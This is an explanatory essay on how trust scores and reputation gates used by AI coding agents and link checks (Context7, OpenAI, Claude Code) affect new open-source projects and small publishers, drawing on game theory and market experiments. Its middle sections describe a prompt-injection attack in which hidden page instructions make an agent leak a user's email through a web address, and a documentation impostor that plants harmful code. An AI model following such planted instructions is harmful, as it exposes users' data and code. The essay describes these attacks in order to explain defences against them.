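# How Trust Scores for AI Agents Affect New Open-Source Projects and Small Publishers

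## What is a reputation gate, and where does an AI agent meet one?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to search, read, choose and act for a user. A programmer can ask a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, for a feature in plain English, and the agent writes the code, runs it and fixes what breaks. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that coding agents were "already ubiquitous" in its sample of new projects and had built a large proportion of them almost entirely.

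Nearly every program builds on existing code. People who run an open-source project publish its source code and let anyone reuse it. They keep the code in a repository, a folder that also records every past change, most often on the website GitHub. Visitors there can give a repository a star to bookmark it or show approval, and the star count is the usual rough measure of popularity. Programmers publish finished components, called packages or libraries, in a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A program that relies on a package lists it as a dependency, and an installer fetches it from the registry along with everything the package itself relies on.

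*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) describes choosing a dependency as deciding whether to use an outside library at all, then which package and which version, sometimes under a company rule that allows only trusted publishers. Coding agents now make these choices themselves, as *YUL* (2026) describes, sometimes relying on training data that ends at a cutoff date. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 code changes submitted by agents and found that 21.8% used an outside library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency to the project. So even without a filter, a library that nobody has installed yet has few chances to be added by an agent.

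A reputation gate is any rule that blocks, warns about or ranks down a source because of its recorded history or standing. Services that sit between agents and their sources often summarize that history in a trust score, a number or label that a filter, a ranking system or the agent itself takes into account. A newcomer is a legitimate project, publisher or developer with little or no recorded history, and an incumbent is one that already has that history. Newcomers face a cold start, in which nobody can judge them because few people have used them, and this in turn keeps people from using them.

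### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a programmer has written a good library for reading invoices. It has been on GitHub for eight weeks, under a new account, and has thirty stars. A user asks a coding agent to add invoice reading to an accounting program, and the agent looks for documentation through Context7, a real service from the company Upstash that supplies current documentation to coding agents. Context7 gives the agent two tools. One finds a library's identifier in Context7's catalogue, and the other fetches documentation for that identifier. KDnuggets' *How to Give Claude Code Up-to-Date Documentation With Context7* demonstrates both tools with Claude Code.

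The first tool needs a library name as well as the user's question. Both fields are mandatory in the tool description that Glama's *Resolve Context7 Library ID* reproduces. That already hurts the invoice library. Nobody in this exchange has heard of it, so unless the agent happens on words close to its title or description, the search will probably be for some older library that the model remembers. (Models also have preferences of their own among sources, whatever the scores.)

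Getting into the catalogue is the easier step. Context7 allows anyone to submit a public repository by pasting its address into a form, even if they don't own it (*Adding Libraries*). If nobody has submitted the repository, the agent finds nothing. Context7 indexes only English documentation, so a repository with instructions mostly in Portuguese, for example, may not get in. Automatic refreshing of entries also depends on popularity. The invoice library's author can avoid relying on it by setting up a trigger that refreshes the entry after every change, but if an author doesn't know about the trigger, agents may read old instructions.

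Context7 then ranks results from more than 110,000 libraries. Gules explains in *How Redis Search Powers Millions of Searches in Context7* that a match in a library's title counts more than one in its description, which counts more than one in its web address. Libraries with a "verified" badge get a small bonus. Popularity adds points on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. If popularity were measured in stars, going from 30 to 300 would add as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000, and a thousandfold lead would be worth only three times as much as a tenfold lead. Gules says the aim is to help popular libraries without burying the others, and the formula fits that aim. By default, a language model then reorders the results.

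A company can go further and exclude libraries from its agents' searches entirely. Context7's *Manage Policies* lists the filters that an administrator can apply to every search by the team's agents: a trust score of at least 4 or at least 7 out of 10, a minimum of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 stars, similar minimums for a website's links and visitors, or verified libraries only. The administrator can also name exceptions. Upstash gives 1,000 stars as an example of a threshold that teams might want. Gules shows a policy that requires verification, a trust score of 4, and either 1,000 stars for a repository or 100 linking domains for a website. Of 100,181 libraries, 22,611 pass. Many of the other 77,570 are presumably abandoned, trivial or bad, so they are not all newcomers excluded unfairly. But the invoice library would be excluded too, so the agent would never see its name.

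If no such policy applies, the library may reach the agent's short list with a reputation label, which Mintlify's reference for the tool lists as High, Medium, Low or Unknown. According to Context7's documentation, the model also receives instructions to weigh the match with the name, the fit of the description, the number of code snippets, the source's reputation and a separate benchmark score. The copy of the instructions on Glama describes sources with a High or Medium reputation as "more authoritative" and limits the model to three lookups per question, after which it must use the best result so far. The instructions don't forbid choosing a Low source, so a model could still pick the invoice library if it fits the request much better than anything else. If a rival fits about as well, a Low label counts against the library, and the model can pass it over without the user knowing there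 was a choice.

### What goes into Context7's scores

The label and the trust score are two forms of one measure, since Context7's technical reference defines the trust score as a "source reputation score" from 0 to 10. Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7* gives the fullest list of inputs. The last column below is a rough judgment of how a newcomer would fare on each.

| Input | Applies to | Within a newcomer's reach in the first week? |
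|---|---|---|
| Account age | Repositories | No |
| Total stars across the account's repositories | Repositories | Hardly |
| Followers | Repositories | Hardly |
| Number of repositories | Repositories | A few |
| Activity level and a complete profile | Repositories | Yes |
| Domain authority (an estimate of a site's standing in search, built largely from links) | Websites | No |
| Backlinks (links from other sites) | Websites | Hardly |
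| Referring domains (how many different sites link) | Websites | Hardly |
| Encrypted connection and overall presentation | Websites | Yes |

Shannon gives no weights. Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025) adds that the score evaluates the organisation, not the individual repository. A library that a large company released yesterday therefore starts with the company's years of history, while the invoice library, on a fresh account, starts with none. The invoice library's quality will raise its score only as fast as it brings its author stars and followers.

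Upstash introduced the score to stop a particular kind of impersonation. In its example, a search for Next.js, a popular framework for building websites from the company Vercel, returns two nearly identical entries. One comes from Vercel's repository and has 9,372 snippets and a benchmark score of 82.2. The other comes from a personal account and has 9,375 snippets, the same benchmark score, and a description calling it the most "trustable" Next.js documentation. Those figures give a model no reason to prefer the real one, and the rule about snippet counts slightly favors the copy. Whoever controls the copy could add a few harmful lines to the thousands of honest ones, and an agent might then write them into a user's program. Once Context7 labels Vercel's entry High and the copy Low, the model chooses Vercel's. Upstash presents this as an illustration and gives no count of trials.

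Each time Context7 indexes a library, its benchmark tests the stored documentation with common questions about the product. Several language models grade the answers, and the average becomes the score. The benchmark could not have told a faithful copy from the original, because it tests content and both would score the same. An honest newcomer such as the invoice library could score 90 in its first week. Upstash describes the benchmark as a way of choosing between sources that already have a high reputation, while Shannon gives it a wider role in ranking similar libraries. Neither specifies how far a high score can make up for a Low reputation label.

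Context7 also repairs weak documentation, as Upstash's *How Context7 Researches Its Own Weak Spots* (2026) explains. When an answer scores badly, an agent reads the library's source code, works out a better answer and stores it for similar questions. On Upstash's own set of hard questions, the average score rose from 4.0 to 6.4 out of 10. But repairs start from queries, so a library that people rarely ask about will get few repairs.

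As a second safeguard in the Next.js case, Context7 lowers the reputation of cloned repositories for being clones. Without that, the copy would be labeled Low only because it has little history, which is also true of the invoice library. Old accounts and stars are harder to fake than snippet counts, although people do buy both. An honest fork, where new maintainers copy an abandoned project to keep it alive, might still look like a clone, and Upstash does not explain how it tells them apart. Context7 runs a similar score for skills, which are ready-made instructions that an agent can load for a type of task. AltexSoft reports that a skill scoring below 3 out of 10 is new or unverified, which puts two different conditions in the same band.

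An owner can claim a library on Context7 by placing a file with a key in the repository or on the website to prove they control it. According to Context7's *Claim Your Library*, claimants get usage figures, higher refresh limits and control over how the documentation appears. They can also write the title and description that agents see, but Context7's *Library Owners* now prohibits slogans and instructions to AI agents, which would probably have ruled out "trustable".

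When Shannon described the system, claiming a library was also enough to earn the verified badge, which was only a mark on the website. Under the current rules in Context7's *Verify Your Library*, verified libraries rank higher, and a claim only lets the owner apply for the badge. Libraries with a trust score of 9 or a place among the 100 most used get it automatically. Applicants get it immediately if they meet any one of these criteria: a trust score above 7, 250 stars for a repository, 200 referring domains for a website, or a place in the top 1% by popularity. Everyone else fills in a short free form and can ask for a manual review if refused. The invoice library could use this last route without a minimum number of stars, but the requirements describe real libraries "with actual users", so a new library still faces the cold start problem.

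### Checking the address instead of the site

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a link check that works on a different principle. It starts from the fact that a web address can carry data. An attacker can hide instructions in a page that tell the agent to request an address on the attacker's site with the user's email address added to the end. If the agent follows them, the attacker can read the email address in the server's records, and the user may notice nothing.

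Before an agent in ChatGPT opens an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether that exact address is in an index of public addresses. A crawler, a program that moves through the web recording pages, builds the index without access to anyone's conversations. An address in the index is therefore unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent can open it. If the address is missing, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning first.

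OpenAI considered the more obvious rule, a list of well-known sites, and gives two reasons it falls short. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on a hostile one. People also use far more than the most popular sites, so a strict list would raise frequent false alarms, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them without thinking.

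The check does not rate the site, and OpenAI says a page can pass and still mislead. It is a borderline case of a reputation gate, since the only "recorded history" it uses is whether the crawler has seen the address. It can still put newcomers at a disadvantage. If the invoice library's documentation went online this morning, an agent may skip it for another site this afternoon. One visit from the crawler fixes that, whereas stars take months to accumulate. A famous company's new page goes through the same check, although incumbents would keep an advantage if the crawler reached well-linked sites sooner, which OpenAI does not discuss. Publishers who ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites have a more lasting problem, because ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to those sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*.

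Warnings can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to age. In March 2026, ChatGPT flagged links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, as potentially unsafe but did not flag links to its Democratic counterpart, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026). OpenAI attributed this to a technical glitch. It was a false positive, meaning that a gate treated a legitimate source as harmful. The mistake made the news because WinRed is prominent, but the same mistake about a documentation site with forty readers a day would not.

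Claude Code still uses site lists. Amplifying analyzed leaked Claude Code source code and counted 89 preapproved entries in the tool that fetches web pages. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's cloud sessions also start with a default list of permitted domains, and users change the settings when the agent needs to reach others. A new site outside the default list therefore depends on a user who already knows it is worth adding.

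### Which losses count as harm

A newcomer that agents ignore has not necessarily suffered from a gate. Its library may simply be worse. The harm at issue, cold-start harm, is the adoption that a legitimate newcomer loses compared with an equally good source that has a history. Write *A*(*q*, *h*) for the adoption that a source of quality *q* and history *h* can expect. Then:

cold-start harm = *A*(newcomer's quality, incumbent's history) − *A*(newcomer's quality, newcomer's history)

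Suppose an established invoice library gains 800 users in a month and a new one gains 200. Suppose also that the new library, with the same code and documentation but the incumbent's record, would have gained 450. The harm is then 250 users, not the full gap of 600. The other 350 users went to the incumbent because it was better, and a fair gate would not change that.

Nobody observes that middle figure directly, so most adoption statistics are of little use here. The cleanest evidence comes from holding the content fixed and varying only the history or the label. Upstash's Next.js pair comes close, with equal benchmark scores and different labels, but it has an impostor in place of a newcomer. Rejecting an impostor is a benefit of the gate, so it doesn't count toward the gate's harm.

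"Equally good" also covers maintenance, because users want a library whose maintainers will still fix bugs next year. If a new library's author is more likely to abandon it, the library is lower quality, and it is fair for it to lose users for that reason. The loss is cold-start harm when the author is just as committed but has no record to prove it. Outsiders can't tell these two kinds of author apart in the first months.

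Trust scores cause only some cold-start harm. People and models tend to favor familiar names even when there is no score. The harm a gate adds is how much more a newcomer loses with the score switched on than it would with the score switched off.

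## Why would a careful gate turn away good newcomers?

A gate can be the right policy for the people it protects even if honest newcomers lose many users because of it. The case for it rests only on an estimate of how many new projects are malicious and how much harm a malicious one does, not on prejudice against newcomers.

Call whoever sets the gate's rules the gatekeeper. This could be a company like Upstash, a package registry, or an administrator choosing filters for a team's agents. Say that users gain *B* when the gatekeeper admits a good source and lose *H* when it admits a malicious one, and that refusing a source changes nothing. If *p* is the probability that the source is malicious, admitting it brings users an average of

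(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*

This is positive only when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the admission threshold. *B* counts only the improvement over what the agent would have used instead. If an established invoice library already does the job well, a slightly better new one has a tiny *B*, and so a threshold close to zero. A new library for a job that no existing library does has a larger *B*, so its threshold is much higher and easier to stay under.

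### A thousand newcomers

In an invented example, a malicious source does nine times as much harm as a good one does good (*H* = 9*B*), so the threshold is 10%. A thousand new sources arrive, 200 of them malicious. The gatekeeper can see only that they are new, so it assigns each one the group's base rate, a 20% risk of being malicious. Admitting them all would do 800*B* of good and 1,800*B* of harm, so the gatekeeper does better to refuse all thousand, including the 800 good ones. Offering a better library would not have helped any of those 800 get in, because the gatekeeper doesn't examine the libraries.

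Now let the gatekeeper test each source's content. The test catches 90% of malicious sources and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

| Group | Good | Malicious | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All newcomers | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Those that pass | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Those that the test flags | 40 | 180 | 82% |

The sources that pass are well under the threshold, so the gatekeeper can admit them. Users gain a net 580*B*, compared with nothing when the gate refused everyone. With the same newcomers and the same stakes, the number of good sources excluded fell from 800 to 40 because the gatekeeper could inspect something other than their age.

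So it matters which of Context7's scores an administrator uses. The benchmark score is a kind of content test, but a filter based only on stars or trust score treats the invoice library like the thousand untested newcomers, whatever its benchmark score.

Doctors use similar arithmetic. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between them. If the invented content test costs nothing to run, it changes the gatekeeper's decision when between about 0.6% and 51% of newcomers are malicious. Below that range even a flagged source is safe enough to admit, and above it even a source that passes is too risky.

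The result also moves a great deal with *H*:

| Malicious share of newcomers | Risk after passing the test | If *H* = 9*B* (threshold 10%) | If *H* = 99*B* (threshold 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | Safe enough even untested | Admit after the test |
| 20% | 2.6% | Admit after the test | Refuse |
| 60% | 14% | Refuse | Refuse |

A bad page about styling buttons might waste an hour, while a package that steals passwords could ruin a company. A single minimum score for every use will be too strict for the page or too lax for the package.

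### How good are real tests?

In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to spot malicious Python packages from features of their code, such as encoded text and calls to sensitive functions. They ran it on about 91,800 releases published on PyPI over 37 days, 216 of them known to be malicious. When set to flag releases more readily, it caught 91% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones (9,152 releases). When set to flag less readily, it caught 43% of the malicious releases and wrongly flagged only 81 good ones.

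Under the admission rule, these figures mean that admitting an untested release is worthwhile unless a malicious one does more than about 424 times as much harm as a good one does good. For releases that pass the loose setting, that ratio rises to about 4,100. So a gatekeeper who fears very large harms can still admit most releases, but only by refusing thousands of good ones. Many of the releases were updates to existing packages, and the share that is malicious may well be higher among true newcomers.

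The false positives may also fall unevenly across packages. When Montaruli and colleagues applied the loose setting to 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company already used, it wrongly flagged 2.9% of them, not 10%. Perhaps widely used packages look more like what a detector learns to classify as normal. In *MalGuard* (2025), another detector flagged 144 of 64,348 packages, 113 of them correctly. Of the 31 false positives, 25 were test demos that users had uploaded. Such demos are very new packages, though refusing them does little harm. In a more worrying example from *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), three leading scanners all flagged the same harmless package, mainly because of a rule about "shady" links.

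Attackers can also adapt to a test. Montaruli and colleagues disguised malicious packages by rewriting their code without changing its effect. This cut their best model's detection rate from 95% to 24%, although training it on disguised examples raised the rate to 87%. In the invented example, a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 24% would let 152 malicious sources through alongside the 760 good ones. About 17% of the sources that passed would then be malicious, and the gatekeeper would have to refuse everyone again, even though the honest newcomers had not changed.

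### Why newcomers pay dues

So far we have assumed that the share of malicious newcomers is fixed. In practice it depends partly on how gatekeepers treat newcomers, because lenient treatment attracts people with bad records. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation is possible when people can do this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

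The model is a repeated game in which players are paired at random each round. Both players in a pair choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them.

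If names are permanent, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, so cheating leaves a player worse off. But if new names are free, a cheat can take one and look exactly like a real newcomer.

In theory, players could protect cooperation without distrusting newcomers by threatening that if anybody ever cheats, everybody will cheat from then on. But a single mistake, such as pressing the wrong key or losing a connection, would then end cooperation for good. Punishing for only a limited period also fails in a large population, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

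Having newcomers "pay their dues" does work. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats. A newcomer who goes along with this counts as a veteran from the next round.

The dues have to be just large enough to cancel the gain from cheating, which is 1. Take α = 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average. A cheat who returns under a new name has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round. In that round, 90% of partners are veterans, and the cheat loses 2 when a veteran collects dues. The other 10% are newcomers, and the cheat loses the 1 that a veteran could have collected from them. If veterans always collected dues, the expected loss would be 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71. Veterans therefore need to collect dues about 58% of the time, since 0.58 × 1.71 is about 1.

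If mistakes are rare and the population is large, the average payoff per round is close to

1 − α / (2 − α)

With α = 0.1 this is about 0.95, compared with 1 for full cooperation. With α = 0.2, when players stay half as long, it falls to about 0.89. Friedman and Resnick's main theorem is that no equilibrium does significantly better in large populations with a small but persistent rate of mistakes and α below 0.3. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone.

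Good newcomers are at a disadvantage because of whitewashing, in which a cheat returns under a new identity. Veterans must do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start again. Since nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer, real newcomers suffer the same disadvantage. Letting veterans take from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create this disadvantage, even though the veteran gains only half of what the newcomer loses. Friedman and Resnick note that starting newcomers off with low-stakes dealings is less efficient, since nobody receives what the newcomers give up. If identities were expensive or irreplaceable, the disadvantage could disappear.

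Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005), found a similar trade-off using a different model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. Players who judge others by reputation can drive out whitewashers only if they help strangers less than half the time, though the exact figure depends on the starting conditions. Once the whitewashers are gone, average welfare rises in direct proportion to how often players help strangers, so continuing to turn strangers away only lowers welfare.

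*Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) tested the idea on people in a laboratory. Buyers could send a seller up to 10 units, the experimenter tripled the amount, and the seller chose how much to return. Buyers then rated sellers. In one version of the market, sellers could erase their ratings for free and appear as "new". New people also joined during the session, so buyers couldn't be sure whether a "new" seller had just arrived or had erased earlier ratings.

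Buyers sent new sellers an average of 7.38 units when ratings were permanent, but only 4.88 when sellers could erase them. In the market with erasable ratings, 90% of the sellers labeled "new" were whitewashers, who had erased their ratings. Buyers lost 10% on what they sent the whitewashers and gained 40% on what they sent the sellers who were really new. The 90% figure depends partly on how few new sellers Wibral let in, but honest newcomers clearly lost out. Buyers would have done better to send "new" sellers nothing. Because they still sent something, the penalty for being new was too small to deter cheating, and sellers with mostly bad ratings earned more than those with mostly good ones.

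### Does the theorem fit software and publishing?

Players in Friedman and Resnick's game can't see what a partner will do until it has happened, but a programmer or an agent can inspect a package before running it. If inspection caught every malicious package, a publisher couldn't get one through by taking a new name, and there would be no need to impose dues on newcomers. Real tests catch only some malicious packages, so there is still some reason for dues.

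Inspection can also expose whitewashing directly, because a gatekeeper may recognize a package's code even after its name has changed. Montaruli and colleagues compared the code of the malicious packages their detector had caught and sorted them into 22 campaigns. Packages in the same campaign usually appeared within a few days of each other.

Changes made after inspection are harder to guard against. *CHASE* (2026) notes that some packages start out harmless and turn malicious in a later update. An agent can avoid this by installing only the exact version that somebody has tested, but then it also misses security fixes. A publisher can likewise change a page after an agent's supplier has checked it. Dues make more sense here because they give an author something to lose by misbehaving later.

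They don't guarantee good behavior, however. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a provider whose reputation attracts business, and point out that a better reputation also leaves more to steal. In a simplified version of their formula, the immediate gain from cheating instead of working honestly is

(θ − *f*)*v* − κ

Here *v* is the value of the business that customers entrust to the provider, θ is the share it could steal, *f* is its honest fee, and κ is the cost of starting over. If θ is 50%, *f* is 5% and κ is 20, the gain from cheating is 25 when *v* is 100 and 430 when *v* is 1,000. A fixed cost of starting over therefore deters cheating less as the business grows. A successful provider still won't necessarily cheat, because a good reputation also brings more honest income in future.

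Requiring a track record also doesn't deter cheats who can quickly fake one, so only honest newcomers bear the full burden of building it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, an open system in which AI agents have public identities and ratings. The study removed feedback that appeared to come from one party using many identities. Of the agents that had received such feedback, 77.9% on one blockchain and 86.8% on another had no valid rating left.

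How much an agent can learn by inspecting a publisher's work depends on the subject. An agent can check a new documentation site by running its code examples, but reading a new local news site's article more closely won't establish whether it reported a council vote correctly, and there may be no second report to compare it with. The case for relying on a publisher's track record is therefore stronger for news than for documentation. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) treats dues for newcomers as an inherent social cost in an open network of scientists, where anyone can create a new identity almost for free.

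The biggest mismatch is that every newcomer in Friedman and Resnick's game gets a partner in every round, so it can accept worse treatment at first and still build a record. A library that agents never see can't do that. The theorem justifies treating newcomers worse for a while, but not a gate that keeps them out altogether. Gatta and colleagues' model has the same problem, because a provider with no track record gets no business. They give each new identity a small initial record so that it can enter the market.

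### Who pays for the mistakes?

*B* and *H* have so far stood for users' gains and losses, but gatekeepers have their own interests. A gatekeeper can expect blame when a malicious package gets through, because the victims know who supplied it. It can expect very little blame for refusing a good project, because users don't know what they missed and the project's author may never learn why nobody used it.

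Suppose the gatekeeper in the invented example bears all of *H* but gets only a tenth of *B*. Its own threshold is then 1.1% instead of 10%. Newcomers that pass the content test still carry a 2.6% risk, so the gatekeeper refuses them, and users lose 760 good sources even though the risk was worth taking for them.

Gatekeepers can also prefer to let packages in, as PyPI's administrators did because each false alarm made work for them. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two members of PyPI's maintainer community and an academic security researcher. They found that PyPI's administrators considered even a 0.01% false positive rate too high. With about 20,000 releases a week, that rate would produce two false alarms a week. But an administrator was willing to spend only about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and removing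 the 20 or so malicious packages found each week already took up that time. PyPI had started a trial of automatic scanning in 2020 and switched it off two years later.

Montaruli and colleagues found that the software company could use a stricter policy because it had so few packages to check. Even the loose setting produced only 46 false alarms in 37 days, which a security engineer could review in a few minutes a day. In both cases somebody looks at a flagged package before rejecting it. A minimum star count rejects packages without that review. The policy Gules uses as an example excludes 77,570 libraries without raising an alarm, so the administrator has no work to do and no particular reason to find out how many of them were good.

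## When does a slow start become lasting exclusion?

A cold start delays every newcomer. The delay becomes lasting exclusion when a library needs evidence to pass a gate but can collect that evidence only after passing it. Few people see the library, so few use it, and too little evidence builds up for it to pass.

The loop usually isn't completely closed, because some requests bypass the gate. A user may ask for the library by name, or work for a company that sets no filter. How long a newcomer waits depends heavily on the number of these requests.

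### A hundred uses

Suppose a gate admits a library after 100 recorded uses. Agents receive 1,000 requests a month for invoice reading, 20% of them bypass the gate, and the new invoice library is chosen for 5% of those. It gets 10 uses a month (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05) and qualifies after 10 months. If people then leave more of their choices to agents that apply the gate, and only 2% of requests bypass it, the library gets one use a month and needs 100 months to qualify, more than eight years. To qualify in 10 months, it would have to be chosen for 50% of the bypass requests instead of 5%.

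In general, the wait in months is

*T* = *N* / (*R* × *b* × *w*)

where *N* is the number of uses the gate requires, *R* the number of relevant requests per month, *b* the share that bypass the gate and *w* the share of those that the newcomer wins. Only *w* depends on how good the library is.

A long wait can easily become permanent. If the author has a 5% chance of giving up each month, the library has about a 60% chance of surviving for 10 months and a 0.6% chance of surviving for 100. The gate may also count only recent uses. If it counts those from the past 12 months, a library that gains 10 uses a month still qualifies in its tenth month, but one that gains a single use a month never has more than 12 counted and never qualifies. If its author gives up, the gatekeeper sees an abandoned library that almost nobody used, and the exclusion seems justified.

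### Does early popularity last?

The example leaves out imitation. People often choose what others have chosen, so a lead that began by chance could keep growing. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this by running several copies of the same market. In this experiment, known as Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

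Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who saw no counts, and a song's market share varied more from world to world than chance would explain. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in one column, most downloaded first, than in random positions on a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any level of success.

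Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, went further and inverted the popularity ranking partway through, in a market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed the data and found that the market was recovering. The reversal had swapped the counts of 24 pairs of songs. In all 20 pairs where this promoted the worse song, the better song then gained ground. Although the best song had dropped to the bottom of a long list, the later half of participants downloaded it more often than the worst song, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

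An inferior option can hold its lead only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the early choosers happened to pick it. If people go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of the next group choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%, and only 45% of the group after that choose A.

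Van de Rijt asked 5,068 people online to choose between two options in each of seven questions, on topics such as wallpaper, music and imaginary election candidates. Among people who saw no popularity figures, between 31% and 41% chose the weaker option. For another group, van de Rijt invented starting votes that gave the weaker option about 93% of the total. The better option still overtook it in all seven questions.

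The stronger option didn't always catch up when popularity also determined what people could see. In another version of the experiment, the program picked two earlier votes at random for each new vote. If they were for different options, a participant chose between the two. If they were for the same option, the program recorded another vote for it without asking anybody. The weaker option won 53.6% of participants' choices in one question and 55.1% in another, and van de Rijt reports that it locked in on both. With only 550 participants, the 53.6% could be due to chance.

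The arithmetic of this design is more informative than the count of two out of seven. Let *p* be the weaker option's share of past votes and *c* the probability that someone who sees both options chooses it. Its share of new votes is then

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*c*

Let *p* be the leading option's current share of votes, and *c* the share of people who choose it among those who see both options. The leader's share of new votes is at least *p* only when *c* is at least one half. So if most people who see both options prefer the better one, the better one will eventually catch up, but it may take a very long time. If the weaker option leads with *p* at 93% and *c* at 40%, it still gets 91.7% of new votes, compared with 40% if everybody saw both options.

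A minimum star count is harsher than this experiment, because a library below the minimum cannot appear in a filtered search. A ranking that favors popular libraries is milder, as long as agents look far enough down the list.

### Would a newcomer bother to enter?

All 48 songs were in the market from the start, but a programmer who expects to wait eight years for users may never write the library, and nobody can measure how good it would have been. *Ratings Design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) models this decision.

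In the model, a firm pays a one-off cost to enter a market. It can serve a limited number of customers at a time and cannot change its price. Its quality is either high or low, and at first nobody, including the firm, knows which. Its rating is the probability that its quality is high, given its reviews so far. Customers use the ratings to decide where to go, knowing that a popular firm may have to turn them away.

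This produces a cutoff rating above which firms sell out and below which they get no customers who use ratings. If the cutoff is 0.6, customers crowd into a firm rated 0.9 until it can serve only two-thirds of them. Trying that firm is then worth no more than going to one rated 0.6.

Good reviews can raise the sales of a firm below the cutoff, and bad ones can't reduce them. A firm that already sells out can't gain from another good review, but it could lose its customers after a run of bad ones. Most reviews therefore go to firms above the cutoff, even though the firms below it need them more. Firms below the cutoff get reviews only from a small stream of customers who ignore ratings, which serves the same purpose as the bypass in the invented example. Without those customers, a firm that started below the cutoff would stay there.

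Vellodi's remedy is to stop adding reviews to a firm's rating once it reaches a certain level, called tenure. The firm then keeps its rating and its customers for as long as it stays in business. If newcomers start with a rating of 0.4 and get tenure at 0.8, a newcomer that survives long enough has a 50% chance of getting tenure, and a fifth of the firms with tenure will be low quality. Customers lose something by continuing to buy from that fifth. But the prospect of tenure makes it more worthwhile for firms to enter, and when enough firms have tenure, no customers are turned away. Vellodi proves that, with tenure set at the right level, this gain outweighs the loss, and customers do better than under any other rule that only slows or stops reviews based on a firm's current rating.

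The result depends on fixed prices. When Vellodi lets firms set their own prices, highly rated firms can charge more, so another good review is still worth having. Firms with low ratings charge less, and the lowest-rated ones that still trade pay customers to come, because the reviews are worth more to them than the payment. Every firm then wants more reviews, and the best policy is to publish them all.

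### How much of this applies to free software?

Full transparency works in Vellodi's model because new entrants can undercut incumbents on price. A free library can't undercut a free incumbent unless somebody subsidizes its users. Vellodi makes the same point about phone apps, of which 97% on Google Play and 95% on Apple's store were free in December 2024.

The capacity limit fits open source much less well, because a package can serve a million programs as easily as one. Vellodi argues that the model can still describe markets with weak limits, such as apps, where a few firms could serve everybody but each review reveals little. But customers benefit from tenure because it brings in enough firms to serve them all, and that benefit is small when one library could serve everyone. The closest thing to a capacity limit in open source is probably the time maintainers have for bug reports and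 questions.

Tenure could also be dangerous for software. Vellodi assumes that a firm's quality never changes, but a harmless package can turn malicious in an update. A registry that ignored new reports about established packages would miss those cases. Capping the credit for popularity while still acting on reports of harm might be safer.

Vellodi's best policy also restricts new firms, since customers who use ratings visit only firms with tenure. The market stays open because the threshold for tenure is just low enough to make entry worth its cost, given how slowly reviews arrive from people who ignore ratings. An administrator who requires 1,000 stars because it is a round number hasn't calculated whether new projects can reach that threshold soon enough to make entry worthwhile.

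### Paying for a reputation on Taobao

Newcomers who can cut their prices seem to do so to build a reputation. Fan, Ju and Xiao (2016), in *Reputation Premium and Reputation Management*, studied a random quarter of the sellers on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, from March 2010 to April 2011. They compared 329,169 new sellers with 104,138 established ones. On Taobao, a sale adds one point to the seller's score unless the buyer leaves a neutral or negative rating, and the site turns the score into a grade that buyers see. A seller can therefore raise their grade by selling many items at low prices.

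For an established seller, a rise of one grade increased monthly revenue by about 38%. New sellers who rose a grade made about 5% more sales but received about 3% less per sale. Fan and colleagues conclude that new sellers cut their prices to reach the next grade sooner. The researchers also followed 32,443 sellers who had started in the same month and found that they cut prices less after reaching a well-known milestone grade.

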